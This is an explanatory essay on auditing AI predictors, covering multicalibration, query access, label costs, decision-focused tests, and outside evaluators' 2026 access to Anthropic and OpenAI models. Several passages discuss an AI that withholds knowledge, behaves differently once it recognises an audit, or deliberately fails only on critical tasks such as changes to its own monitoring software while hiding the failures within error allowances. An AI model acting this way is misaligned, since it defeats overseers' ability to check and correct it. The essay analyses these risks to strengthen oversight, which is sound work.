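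Suppose an AI is asked about claims concerning cliques of size 3, 4 and so on, up to some maximum. Each claim is about a single bit derived from the number of cliques of that size, and the bit is as hard to compute as the number itself. One test computes the answers for size 3 directly and accepts if the outcome agrees, so an AI that passes must be right about nearly all of those claims. Each of the other tests checks claims about one size by asking the AI about the size below, so claims about size 4 are checked using the AI's answers about size 3. To pass every test, the AI has to solve the problem for the largest cliques, which none of the tests could do without the AI's answers.

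The AI may still be wrong about a few networks, and a test with a thousand questions could easily include one of those networks. The tests therefore replace each question with several random ones whose answers together determine the original answer.

In the theorem, $\varepsilon$ is 1/(100*j*), where *j* is now the largest clique size. Each test takes about $N^3$ steps and *N* queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the value of *j*. For 1,000 points, that is about a billion steps and a thousand queries. If *a* were 1/2, the AI would need about $10^{30}$ steps to pass when *j* = 20 and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$. Halving the error squares the number of steps the AI needs, so it would need about $10^{60}$ when *j* = 40 and $\varepsilon = 0.00025$.

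The lower bound has $1/\varepsilon$ in the exponent and the upper bound has $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the exact dependence on $\varepsilon$ is still unknown. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version of the lower bound under a milder assumption, that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one. That version applies only to much smaller errors, and its truths take exponential time to generate.

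The clique example is encouraging for an overseer because it shows that small tests with query access can sometimes force a far stronger AI to do the required computation. An AI that withheld what it knew about the largest cliques by stating 0.5 would fail such tests, although it could pass small tests that used only its recorded predictions. But an overseer can't require an AI to pass every small query test on every kind of claim, because for some truths no AI that is feasible to build and run could do so.

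### The argument for query access

Dwork and colleagues argue from this that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those programs, instead of seeing only their past predictions.

For some truths, an auditor with limited computing power can catch a bad predictor by querying it but not by studying its recorded predictions. Without query access, the auditor can therefore miss errors it could otherwise have found. The conclusion about courts also depends on three assumptions: that errors of this kind occur in real programs, that auditors can find the tests that expose them, and that the benefit of access outweighs any harm, such as lost trade secrets.

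The limit on computing power is realistic, and the argument depends on it. An auditor who could run every possible test could detect any error from outcomes alone, as the first section showed.

Given the hardness assumption, queries provably reveal more. A predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ can always pass the tests that see recorded predictions, but in the clique example a predictor of that size is far too small to pass the query tests. Dwork and colleagues constructed the truth in that example to produce this gap, so the result shows that queries can matter but not how often they do.

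The step to real programs is the weakest. The clique tests work because a known rule links each answer to the answers on smaller problems. Mathematics and software have many such rules. For example, an auditor can check a claim about a program's final output by asking about the intermediate results. But no comparable rule lets an auditor work out whether one defendant will reoffend from predictions about others. An auditor could still change one entry in a defendant's file, such as the address, and see whether the score changes. This shows whether the program relies on that entry, but a change in the score doesn't prove an error, since the true risk may differ too.

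Query access also helps only if the AI responds to the auditor as it does in ordinary use, and an AI that recognises an audit may not. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists awareness of evaluation among the limitations of testing only the final version of a model.

The argument makes a good case for query access as a minimum, especially where claims break down into smaller claims that the auditor can check. It doesn't show that query access is enough, since in the cipher example the auditor would need the AI's code. Even code access has limits, because cryptographic results show that some hidden behaviours escape every efficient test, including tests that can read the whole system.

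### Evaluators' access in late 2026

In October and November 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators more access to their systems. That access is only analogous to the four levels, and the companies don't make the comparison themselves. The evaluators look more for dangerous behaviour than for wrong probabilities, and they can also read documents and talk to staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including the architecture of its models.

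OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. Staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can run some of their own evaluations and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is more than query access but well short of code access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

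*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other evaluators at OpenAI, who have different access. METR can sample from saved versions of a model during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose new experiments based on earlier results, so it can ask the adaptive questions that give query access its extra power. Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, comes closer to code access, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

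Access to saved versions matters because an indistinguishability guarantee covers one fixed predictor, while training produces a long series of them. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

Evaluators can't always publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check that evidence. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under a stricter limit. It can't publish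 the results, which will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

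## What a richer class costs in labelled data

Generating outcomes from the AI's predictions takes almost no effort, but real outcomes require labels, and in oversight an expert may need hours to produce one label. A richer class of tests requires more labels, although the number of labels grows far more slowly than the number of tests.

### Why every test needs labels

Changing the training method doesn't remove this need for labelled data. Suppose a predictor passes every test in a class with error $\varepsilon$. Each test then accepts the predictor's simulated outcomes at a rate within $\varepsilon$ of its rate on real outcomes. Hu and colleagues point out that learning such a predictor, by any method, therefore means estimating every test's acceptance rate on real outcomes. Unless the developer already knows those rates, the information has to come from labels.

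The same labels can serve all the tests at once, which keeps the cost down. Take one test and *n* random labelled cases. By a standard inequality, the test's acceptance rate on these cases differs from its true rate by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the class *G* contains $|G|$ tests, the probability that at least one estimate is that far off is at most $|G|$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, the overseer needs no more than

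$$n = \frac{\ln(2|G|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one test takes about 18,400 labels and a million tests take about 87,500. A million times as many tests cost less than five times as many labels, because the chance of a bad estimate shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate. Accuracy is more expensive, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of labels.

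This label requirement applies to auditing a finished predictor with a class of tests that the overseer chose in advance. The calculation fails if someone picks tests after looking at the labels, as an adaptive checker would. It also fails during training, because after the first correction the predictor depends on the labels used so far, and those labels no longer give an unbiased estimate of its errors.

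Dwork and colleagues gave the first bound for training, on the order of $\ln(|G|/\varepsilon\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ labels. A fourth power can arise because the training loop, in the version Hu and colleagues analyse, may run for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and draws about $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh labels in each. With constants set to one, training against a million tests at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would require about two billion labels.

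### Counting tests by what they can tell apart

The logarithm of the number of tests is a crude measure, and it is useless for infinite classes. Hu and colleagues replace it with the fat-shattering dimension, which measures how freely the tests can vary from case to case. Suppose we fix a width $\gamma$ and give each case in some set a reference level. The class shatters the set if, for every way of marking the cases "high" or "low", it contains a test whose *f* is at least $\gamma$ above the level on every high case and at least $\gamma$ below it on every low case. The dimension at width $\gamma$ is the largest number of cases the class can shatter.

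The dimension never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of tests, because each of the $2^n$ ways to mark *n* cases needs a different test. It can be much smaller. For example, a class could have one test for every whole number *t*, which accepts true claims longer than *t* words. This class is infinite, but its dimension is at most 1, because no test in it can be high on a short true claim and low on a longer true one.

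Hu and colleagues prove bounds on the number of labels needed when the developer knows nothing in advance about the truth or about which cases will occur. The number is at least about one eighth of the dimension at width $12\varepsilon$ and, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ times the dimension at width $\varepsilon/25$. These bounds differ widely in the power of $\varepsilon$, but the lower one implies that no finite number of labels is enough if the dimension at width $12\varepsilon$ is infinite. The class of all possible tests has infinite dimension at that width whenever there are infinitely many possible cases and $\varepsilon$ is small.

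### Two equally large classes with opposite costs

Developers usually know something about the truth, and in that case the class of tests alone doesn't determine how much labelled data is needed. Hu and colleagues show this with an example that splits the cases into two equal halves. The overseer and the developer know that every claim in the first half is false, and know nothing about the second half. One class contains every test that rejects all claims in the first half, and the other contains every test that rejects all claims in the second half.

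The classes are mirror images, so any measure that depends only on the tests gives them the same value. But an AI can pass every test confined to the first half without any labels, by stating 0 for each claim there. To pass every test confined to the second half, it has to predict those claims accurately on average, which requires a label for nearly every claim if the truth follows no pattern.

Hu and colleagues also give a general rule for a developer who knows how often each case occurs and has a list of candidate truths. Two tests count as one if they would give nearly the same result under every candidate. In the example, all the tests confined to the first half merge into one. The number of labels the developer needs is then at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the logarithm of the number of tests that remain. There is also a lower limit, because *n* yes-or-no labels have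 only $2^n$ possible outcomes and so can't single out one of more than about $2^n$ candidates that the tests can distinguish.

Dropping tests can even increase the amount of labelled data needed if the developer only wants to do nearly as well as the best predictor in some limited set. With fewer tests, the best predictor in the set may score much better, which makes it harder to match.

### Tight rates for multicalibration and its cheaper relative

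In 2026, researchers found the exact powers of $\varepsilon$ for the main group standards. The table gives the rates that *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) proves or cites, with worked figures for a million tests. The figures set all constants to one and ignore logarithmic factors, so they show the scale of the labelled data needed rather than exact sample sizes.

| Guarantee | Labels, up to constants and logarithmic factors | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
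|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | $\ln\lvert G\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 140,000 | 14 million |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | $\ln\lvert G\rvert/\varepsilon^2 + 1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 240,000 | 45 million |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | $\ln\lvert G\rvert/\varepsilon^2 + (\ln\lvert G\rvert)^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 655,000 | 254 million |
| Multicalibration | $\ln\lvert G\rvert/\varepsilon^2 + 1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1.14 million | 1 billion |

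The first term no longer has the fourth power, because the method takes the labelled cases one at a time. At each step the current prediction rule outputs a probability before it receives the label, so each rule is built without the label it is tested on. For each new case, the final predictor picks one of the saved rules at random. For every class size, there are some classes for which no method can improve on this first term.

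The second term comes from requiring calibration. In these results, a predictor's error in a group is the sum of its gaps at all the values it outputs. Each gap is the distance between the value and the fraction of cases that are true among those in the group that receive it, weighted by the number of such cases. This sum equals the largest advantage of any test that assigns a plus or minus sign to each value. A predictor that rounds its probabilities to within about 0.01 uses about 100 values, so there are $2^{100}$ possible sign patterns. The logarithm of this number is roughly $1/\varepsilon$. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$, as for any other tests, gives roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$, or a million labels at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

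*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this term in general. The original 2018 multicalibration algorithm needed about $1/\varepsilon^7$ labels on the same measure of error, which is $10^{14}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Plain calibration needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000, because a developer can estimate the overall average and state it for every case. Adding a few groups changes this number little, because the developer can state a separate average for each combination of groups.

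In the hard example, there are about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds of case, whose true probabilities rise in small steps. There are few groups, but they are arranged so that if a predictor lumps neighbouring kinds together, or offsets an overestimate in one place with an underestimate in another, the error shows up in some group. To pass, the predictor has to be accurate to within about 0.01 on nearly all of the roughly 100 kinds. This takes about 10,000 labels per kind, or about a million in total.

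The number of groups is therefore not the main reason more labelled data is needed. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) finds the same trade-off when cases arrive one at a time and the predictor must answer each as it arrives. If groups may depend on the prediction, three are enough to produce it: cases where the prediction is clearly too high, clearly too low, and about right.

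Calibrated multiaccuracy, which is enough for many decisions, requires calibration only overall, so Lu and colleagues round estimates at random. Suppose a predictor may state only multiples of 0.1 and its unrounded estimate is 0.43. It states 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.43, so the rounding doesn't harm multiaccuracy. The claims that receive 0.4 now include some with higher estimates and some with lower ones, and their errors largely cancel. With *m* well-spaced values, the remaining calibration error is on the order of $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$. About 10 values are then enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the second term falls from a million labels to 100,000. This doesn't work for multicalibration, because a group might contain only the claims with the higher estimates, whose errors would not cancel.

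A randomised predictor may give the same claim 0.4 on one day and 0.5 on the next. An overseer who wants reproducible answers could ask the developer to pick the prediction at random once for each case and keep it. That works for cases so rare that no single pick matters, and for cases so common that their true rate is easy to estimate. Cases in between need a different method, because they are common enough for one pick to cause a noticeable error but too rare to estimate well. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found such a method in a run of about 24 hours. It achieves the best possible rate for all but very small classes, but running it directly can take exponential time.

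The number of labels needed rises further when an AI has to state several linked quantities, for example how long a repair will take on average and how much repair times typically vary from that average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves that multicalibration then takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ labels for two such quantities and $1/\varepsilon^5$ for three. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 100 million and 10 billion labels. Each added quantity multiplies the number of possible predictions by about $1/\varepsilon$, and the method has to guard against errors at all of them.

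### When a label is an expert's judgement

A class of a million tests is small compared with the class of all circuits of a given size. Dwork and colleagues note that about $s \log s$ bits suffice to describe a circuit with *s* gates. For 1,000 gates, the logarithm of the number of circuits is therefore about 6,900, and multiaccuracy alone needs about 70 million labels at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For a million gates, it needs about 140 billion. In classes this large, the extra million labels for multicalibration add little to the total.

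These figures may be too high, since the number of circuits only sets an upper limit on how many distinctions the class can make. But much of that labelled data is still needed. A thousand gates can compute any yes-or-no function of eight bits, so if the claims fall into 256 equally common kinds, the class contains every yes-or-no test that depends only on a claim's kind. To pass these tests, a predictor must estimate 256 separate rates to within about 0.01, which takes on the order of 2.6 million labels.

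If an expert needs an hour for each claim and works 2,000 hours a year, the 240,000 labels for calibrated multiaccuracy would take 120 years of work, or 14 to 15 months for a team of 100. The same team would need nearly six years for multicalibration and about 350 years for multiaccuracy over all circuits of 1,000 gates. A class that large is practical only where a program can produce the labels, for example by running a function to see whether it returns the right value, and an overseer has the least need to rely on the AI for such claims.

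More labels don't correct for errors that experts make consistently. UK AISI's alignment team warns in its research agenda that human judges may make systematic errors on particular topics, or that a model may find reliable ways to mislead them. If experts approve a certain kind of false claim, a predictor that correctly gives such claims a low probability will fail the test for that kind, and training will push it towards the experts' mistake.

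Replacing the experts with another AI doesn't remove the need for true labels either. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, observes that a model's inputs, outputs and internal signals can look the same whether or not its probabilities match the truth. Without further assumptions, a check that uses only this information can't tell the two cases apart. An AI judge can still save expert time if something else ties its judgements to the truth.

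### Rare failures and who chooses them

An error of $\varepsilon$ also allows the AI to fail completely on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks. Suppose an AI states exactly the right probability for 99% of tasks and is completely wrong on the other 1%. Because the advantage is an average over all tasks, it can't exceed 0.01 for any test, however large. So a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ over a million tasks allows 10,000 such failures, and a richer class doesn't reduce that number.

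The harm these failures do depends on which tasks fail. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually guarantees success on a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases and treats the failures as random draws from the data. In the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model controls which cases fail. For example, suppose 100 of the million tasks are critical, such as changes to the software that monitors the AI itself. If 1% of tasks fail at random, about one critical task will fail. An AI that can recognise the critical tasks could fail on all 100 and get everything else right. No test would then have an advantage above 0.0001, a hundredth of what the guarantee allows.

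UK AISI mentions a partial remedy, averaging over many outputs so that no single one decides anything. This helps against scattered failures, but it helps less if the AI can identify which outputs feed into the same critical decision, since 50 bad answers about one decision still fit easily within an allowance of 10,000. An overseer also can't always average, because some outputs, such as a change to running software, take effect one at a time.

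The other remedy is a smaller $\varepsilon$, but the table shows that the number of labels needed rises quickly. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the allowance falls to 1,000 bad tasks, but multiaccuracy for a million tests takes 14 million labels, many more than there are tasks. To rule out failure on all 100 critical tasks, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.0001. That takes more than a billion labels for multiaccuracy and about a trillion for multicalibration. Having experts check all million tasks would take far fewer labels, so a guarantee this strict makes sense only if it covers far more than a million tasks.

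These rates describe the hardest case, in which outcomes look like coin tosses and a small bias is hard to distinguish from chance. When an AI claims near certainty, one label is enough to expose a wrong answer, so an audit that only looks for outright errors needs far fewer labels. If 1% of confident claims are wrong, about 300 random labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 0.01% are wrong, as with the 100 critical tasks, it takes about 30,000. Wang proves that with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ labels, no method can reliably detect miscalibration in a model whose error rate is $\varepsilon$, so this reduction in labels has a limit. An AI that fails on just one critical task would probably go undetected if experts checked fewer than half of the tasks, chosen at random. It could also hedge by stating 0.5 for claims that it knows to be false, since a few false claims at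 0.5 look like bad luck.

Random sampling also uses most of its labels on tasks that aren't critical. Wang notes that verifying predictions for a group with a share $\pi$ of all cases takes $1/\pi$ times as many labels. Random sampling therefore takes about 10,000 labels for each critical task it turns up. An overseer who can recognise the critical tasks can label all 100 of them instead. But if the AI recognises critical tasks that the overseer overlooks, it can still place its failures there.

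## Choosing tests from the decisions and settings that matter

An overseer can also include only tests that would detect errors harmful to the decisions people will base on the AI's answers. This class can be much smaller than the class of all circuits of a given size. If the AI passes, the overseer knows that the tests detected no errors that would harm those decisions.

In the self-driving example from the first section, Hu and colleagues argue that a detector with twice the average error can be the better one. Suppose 10% of images contain a large obstruction, and consider their test that accepts when the image contains one and the outcome is "obstructed". The first detector assigns these images an obstruction probability of 0 and is exactly right on all others, so its average error is 0.1. The test accepts 10% of real outcomes and no made-up ones, so its advantage is also 0.1. The second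 detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to images with large obstructions and is off by about 0.21 on the others, where the worst it can miss is leaves or a plastic bag. Its average error is 0.2, but the test's advantage is only 0.01.

Hu and colleagues add that a size limit might select the right tests automatically, if large obstructions take fewer gates to recognise than small branches do. That works only where serious errors are easier to detect than minor ones. It can fail in software, where a subtle security flaw matters more than an obvious formatting mistake.

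### Turning a decision into a test

A loss function, $\ell(y, a)$, gives the loss from taking action *a* when the outcome is *y*. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. The same numbers could describe an overseer who must either merge a code change or send it to an expert for review. If *y* = 1 means that the change is faulty, merging a faulty change has a loss of 0.9, reviewing a sound one has a loss of 0.1, and the other two combinations have no loss. When the probability of a fault is *v*, the expected loss is 0.9*v* for merging and 0.1(1 − *v*) for reviewing, so the overseer should review whenever *v* is at least 0.1. The best action at probability *v* is denoted $k_\ell(v)$.

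The overseer could instead ignore the AI and follow some rival rule *c*, which picks an action from the case alone, such as "review every change" or "review changes of more than 100 lines". *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposed training one predictor that can compete with a whole class of rival rules under many different losses, without retraining for each. A predictor *p* is an omnipredictor, with error $\varepsilon$, if for every loss on the list and every rival rule in the class

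$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, c(x))\big] + \varepsilon .$$

This definition mentions only real outcomes. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, connected it to made-up outcomes by building a test from each pair of a loss and a rival rule:

$$u(x, y, v) = \ell(y, c(x)) - \ell(y, k_\ell(v)) .$$

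The test computes how much less loss the overseer incurs by acting on the stated probability *v* than by following the rival rule. It returns a number instead of accept or reject, so its advantage is the gap between its averages on real and made-up outcomes. A predictor satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability if this gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every loss and every rival rule.

Such a predictor is always an omnipredictor, and the proof is short. If outcomes really came from the AI's probabilities, $k_\ell(p(x))$ would be the best possible action in every case. The average saving on made-up outcomes is therefore never negative:

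$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(x, \tilde y, p(x))\big] \ge 0 .$$

The average on real outcomes differs from this by at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, c(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x, y, p(x))\big] \ge -\varepsilon ,$$

which is the omnipredictor inequality rearranged.

### An example with two losses

Suppose the overseer handles changes to a critical system, with the costs above, and changes to a prototype, where either mistake costs 0.5. In both settings, the AI states a 5% chance of a fault for half the changes, although 20% of those changes are faulty. For the other half, it correctly states 80%. The rival rule is to review everything.

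| | Critical system | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of merging a faulty change | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of reviewing a sound change | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Review when the stated probability is at least | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average saving on made-up outcomes | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Average saving on real outcomes | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Advantage of the test | 0.075 | 0.075 |

In both settings, the overseer who trusts the AI merges the first half of the changes and reviews the second, so their decisions differ from the rival rule's only on the first half. On the critical system, the actual average loss from merging one of those changes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, while the loss from reviewing it would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Following the AI's advice therefore adds 0.1 to the loss on half the changes, or 0.05 averaged over all of them, although the AI's probabilities implied a gain.

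On the prototype, the same mistake doesn't make the decision worse. Acting on the AI still beats the rival rule by 0.15, so the omnipredictor inequality holds for this loss and this rival. The AI still fails the test, because the overseer expected a margin of 0.225.

If the AI corrects its probability from 5% to 20%, both advantages fall to zero. The overseer then uses the same probabilities for both decisions, reviewing everything on the critical system and merging the first half on the prototype.

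The strength of the guarantee depends on the rival rules. If none of them can take the hidden feature as input, the AI that states 0.5 for each of 1,000 claims still passes.

### What the two guarantees leave the overseer with

Gopalan and colleagues split each test into two parts, each comparing a loss on real and made-up outcomes. The first part uses the loss of the rival rule, and passing it amounts to multiaccuracy for the functions $\ell(1, c(x)) - \ell(0, c(x))$. The second uses the loss from acting on the AI's probabilities. That loss depends only on the prediction and the outcome, so calibration is enough to pass this part. A predictor that passes both parts also passes the combined test, with the two errors added.

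*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) proved the converse, so loss outcome indistinguishability is equivalent in power to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. The proof needs a neutral action, one with the same loss whatever the outcome, and the rival rules must include always taking it. That rule's loss is identical on real and made-up outcomes, so when it is the rival, any gap must come from the decisions based on the AI. A predictor that passes the test therefore satisfies the calibration part within $\varepsilon$, and the multiaccuracy part then follows within $2\varepsilon$. Neither action in the code example is neutral, but the overseer can measure all losses relative to merging, which makes merging neutral and changes no comparison between actions. The equivalence covers only the calibration errors that can be detected with the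 listed losses, so a short list of losses requires less than full calibration.

Omniprediction alone requires far less. Casacuberta and colleagues show that an omnipredictor can get even the overall average wrong. Their argument applies to the 1,000 claims, where stating 0.5 throughout does as well as any rival rule without access to the feature. If the AI instead states 1 for each true claim and 0.5 for each false one, every prediction either stays the same or moves towards the truth. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that such moves never increase the loss from the resulting decisions, whatever the loss function. The AI is therefore still an omnipredictor, but its average prediction is 0.75 even though only half the claims are true.

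An overseer with an omnipredictor can therefore use its probabilities to choose actions and expect to do about as well as the best rival rule, but can't use them to estimate how many changes are faulty or how much harm the mistakes will do. In the example, adding up the probabilities gives 750 true claims instead of 500.

Loss outcome indistinguishability does support such estimates. The overseer can estimate the expected loss from following the AI, and from following each rival rule, before any outcome is known. This matters in oversight because many outcomes never become known. It requires the labelled data for calibrated multiaccuracy, for which Lu and colleagues found the tight rates. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that most current methods for building omnipredictors may be inefficient, because they aim for the stronger property as an intermediate step.

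### Many possible outcomes but few actions

Full calibration is very hard to achieve when a question has many possible answers, because the number of distinct predictions can grow exponentially with the number of answers. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids this exponential growth by limiting the number of actions each decision-maker can choose from. Its example is a company that sells hospitals a model for diagnosing skin lesions. The hospitals offer different treatments and so have different losses, but each chooses among only a few actions.

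Their standard, decision calibration, covers every loss function with at most *K* actions and every decision rule that would be optimal under some such loss function. For each combination of loss function and rule, the average loss computed from the model's probabilities must match the actual average loss. A hospital can then calculate its average loss in advance, and it can't reduce that loss by switching from its own optimal rule to one that suits a hospital with a different loss function. These alternative rules use only the prediction, whereas the rules in the previous examples could use the case itself.

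Each decision rule divides the possible predictions into *K* regions with straight boundaries, one region for each action. An auditor looks for the division with the largest sum of average errors over the regions. If the sum is too large, the method shifts the predictions in each region by that region's average error and repeats. The number of labels needed is polynomial in the numbers of actions and answers. Finding the worst division exactly is hard, so Zhao and colleagues blur the boundaries and search by gradient descent.

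They tried this on a public set of skin images with seven diagnoses, using a network that was right about 90% of the time. In an illustration with two actions, treat or don't treat, the hospital's actual loss was generally much higher than the loss expected from the network's probabilities. After recalibration the two almost matched. With three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, the method needed about five rounds, and both the average and the worst gap between actual and expected loss shrank. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a standard image set with 1,000 categories, the gains were smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting.

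Zhao and colleagues also work out which decisions confidence calibration supports. This common, weaker standard checks only the probability of the most likely answer. It is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name an answer or say "I don't know", with a fixed penalty for not knowing. That includes an overseer who escalates doubtful answers to an expert at a fixed penalty, but not one who must weigh a missed melanoma against an unnecessary treatment.

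Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds only on average across patients. The company can therefore give it to the hospital, which treats many patients, but the hospital can't give it to a single patient.

### Tests for changed conditions

All these guarantees hold for the mix of cases that supplied the labels. Suppose tomorrow's mix is different, and let *w(x)* be the factor by which case *x* becomes more common. If the link from case to outcome stays the same, then

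$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tomorrow}}\big[y - p(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{today}}\big[w(x)\,(y - p(x))\big] .$$

The right-hand side is the multiaccuracy condition with *w* as the test function. An overseer who puts *w* in the class today therefore controls tomorrow's average error without needing tomorrow's labels. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) built the method in *Universal adaptability* on this observation. They call the condition multicalibration but note that the version they use is multiaccuracy.

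For example, suppose critical changes make up 1% of cases today and 10% tomorrow. Then *w* is 10 for critical changes and about 0.91 for the rest. Test functions must stay between −1 and 1, so the class contains *w*/10, and an error of $\varepsilon$ today becomes at most $10\varepsilon$ tomorrow. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, tomorrow's average prediction could be off by 0.1. If the class contains only an approximation to *w*, the average gap between *w* and the approximation adds to the error. The method can't cover a kind of case that never occurs today, because *w* would not be finite there.

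Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys of about 20,000 people each, linked to death records. They trained on the first survey and estimated the 15-year death rate in the second, whose respondents were on average at lower risk. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first rate as the estimate gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary machine-learning model was off by 1.1 points, and the same model corrected against linear tests was off by 0.5. The standard alternative, which estimates *w* from unlabelled cases in the new population, was off by 2.4. When fitted to each group separately, it did better in some groups. For Hispanic respondents, its error was 0.5 points, against 1.6 for the corrected model.

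A second experiment exaggerated the differences between two sets of interviews about voting. A model corrected against decision-tree tests performed well when a decision tree generated the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic formula generated it. The model corrected against linear tests had low errors overall. So robustness to new conditions depends on whether the class of tests contains something close to the actual shift.

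These results concern averages, and *HappyMap* (2023) confirms that multiaccuracy is enough for them. Decisions require more than multiaccuracy. For a loss test to still hold tomorrow, the class must contain *w* multiplied by that test's function. That function depends partly on the prediction, so the product depends on both the case and the prediction, as multicalibration tests do. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself transfers to the new mix.

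The assumption that the link from case to outcome stays the same is harder to defend for an AI's own work. If a developer retrains the AI, or the AI behaves differently once it recognises that it is in real use, changes that look the same as before may be faulty more often. Reweighting today's cases can't reveal this, because they include no examples of it. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the approach to such shifts with functions that weight cases and outcomes jointly. The overseer then has to anticipate how outcomes will change as well as which cases will become common.

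### Uses and settings that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that overseers can't list every use and every change of conditions in advance. Even the hospitals' losses change as new treatments arrive, and a general-purpose AI has far more uses. If training pushes errors to where the tests can't detect them, those errors will collect in the unlisted uses.

One reply is to cover whole families of losses instead of individual ones. With two actions, the best choice changes at a single threshold whatever the losses, such as 0.1 or 0.5 in the code example. A class that checks the predictions above and below every threshold therefore handles the calibration part for all two-action decisions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) proves that thresholds are enough for every bounded loss, because any such loss, combined with the best response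 to a prediction, behaves like a mixture of threshold decisions. The paper calls the resulting condition proper calibration. A predictor with 100 possible values has only about 100 thresholds, compared with the $2^{100}$ sign patterns of full calibration.

This makes it possible to cover many losses with few extra labels. An earlier method for omniprediction needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ labels, or $10^{20}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with constants set to one. Okoroafor and colleagues come close to the $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000, that a single loss requires. Their result covers all losses that don't swing up and down too much as the action varies, including all convex ones. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) covers many settings as well. It shows that, under mild assumptions, serving infinitely many losses on infinitely many tasks can take about as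 much data as serving one loss on one task.

These results assume that the labelled cases are a random sample from a fixed population. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) proves that universal coverage can fail when cases arrive one at a time and an adversary picks each based on earlier outcomes. Whatever the forecaster does, the adversary can find a sequence and a loss between 0 and 1 for which acting on the forecasts gives an average loss at least 1/12 higher than the better of two simple rival rules. That loss can be identified only in hindsight. An overseer faces something closer to this situation when the AI influences which cases come up.

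In a sequential setting, a forecaster can still offer an unknown user a guarantee if the benchmark is weak enough. *U-Calibration* (2023) constructs forecasts that let every user do nearly as well as they would by relying on one fixed probability throughout. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some users could get closer to that benchmark with their own learning method, so they might reasonably ignore the shared forecasts.

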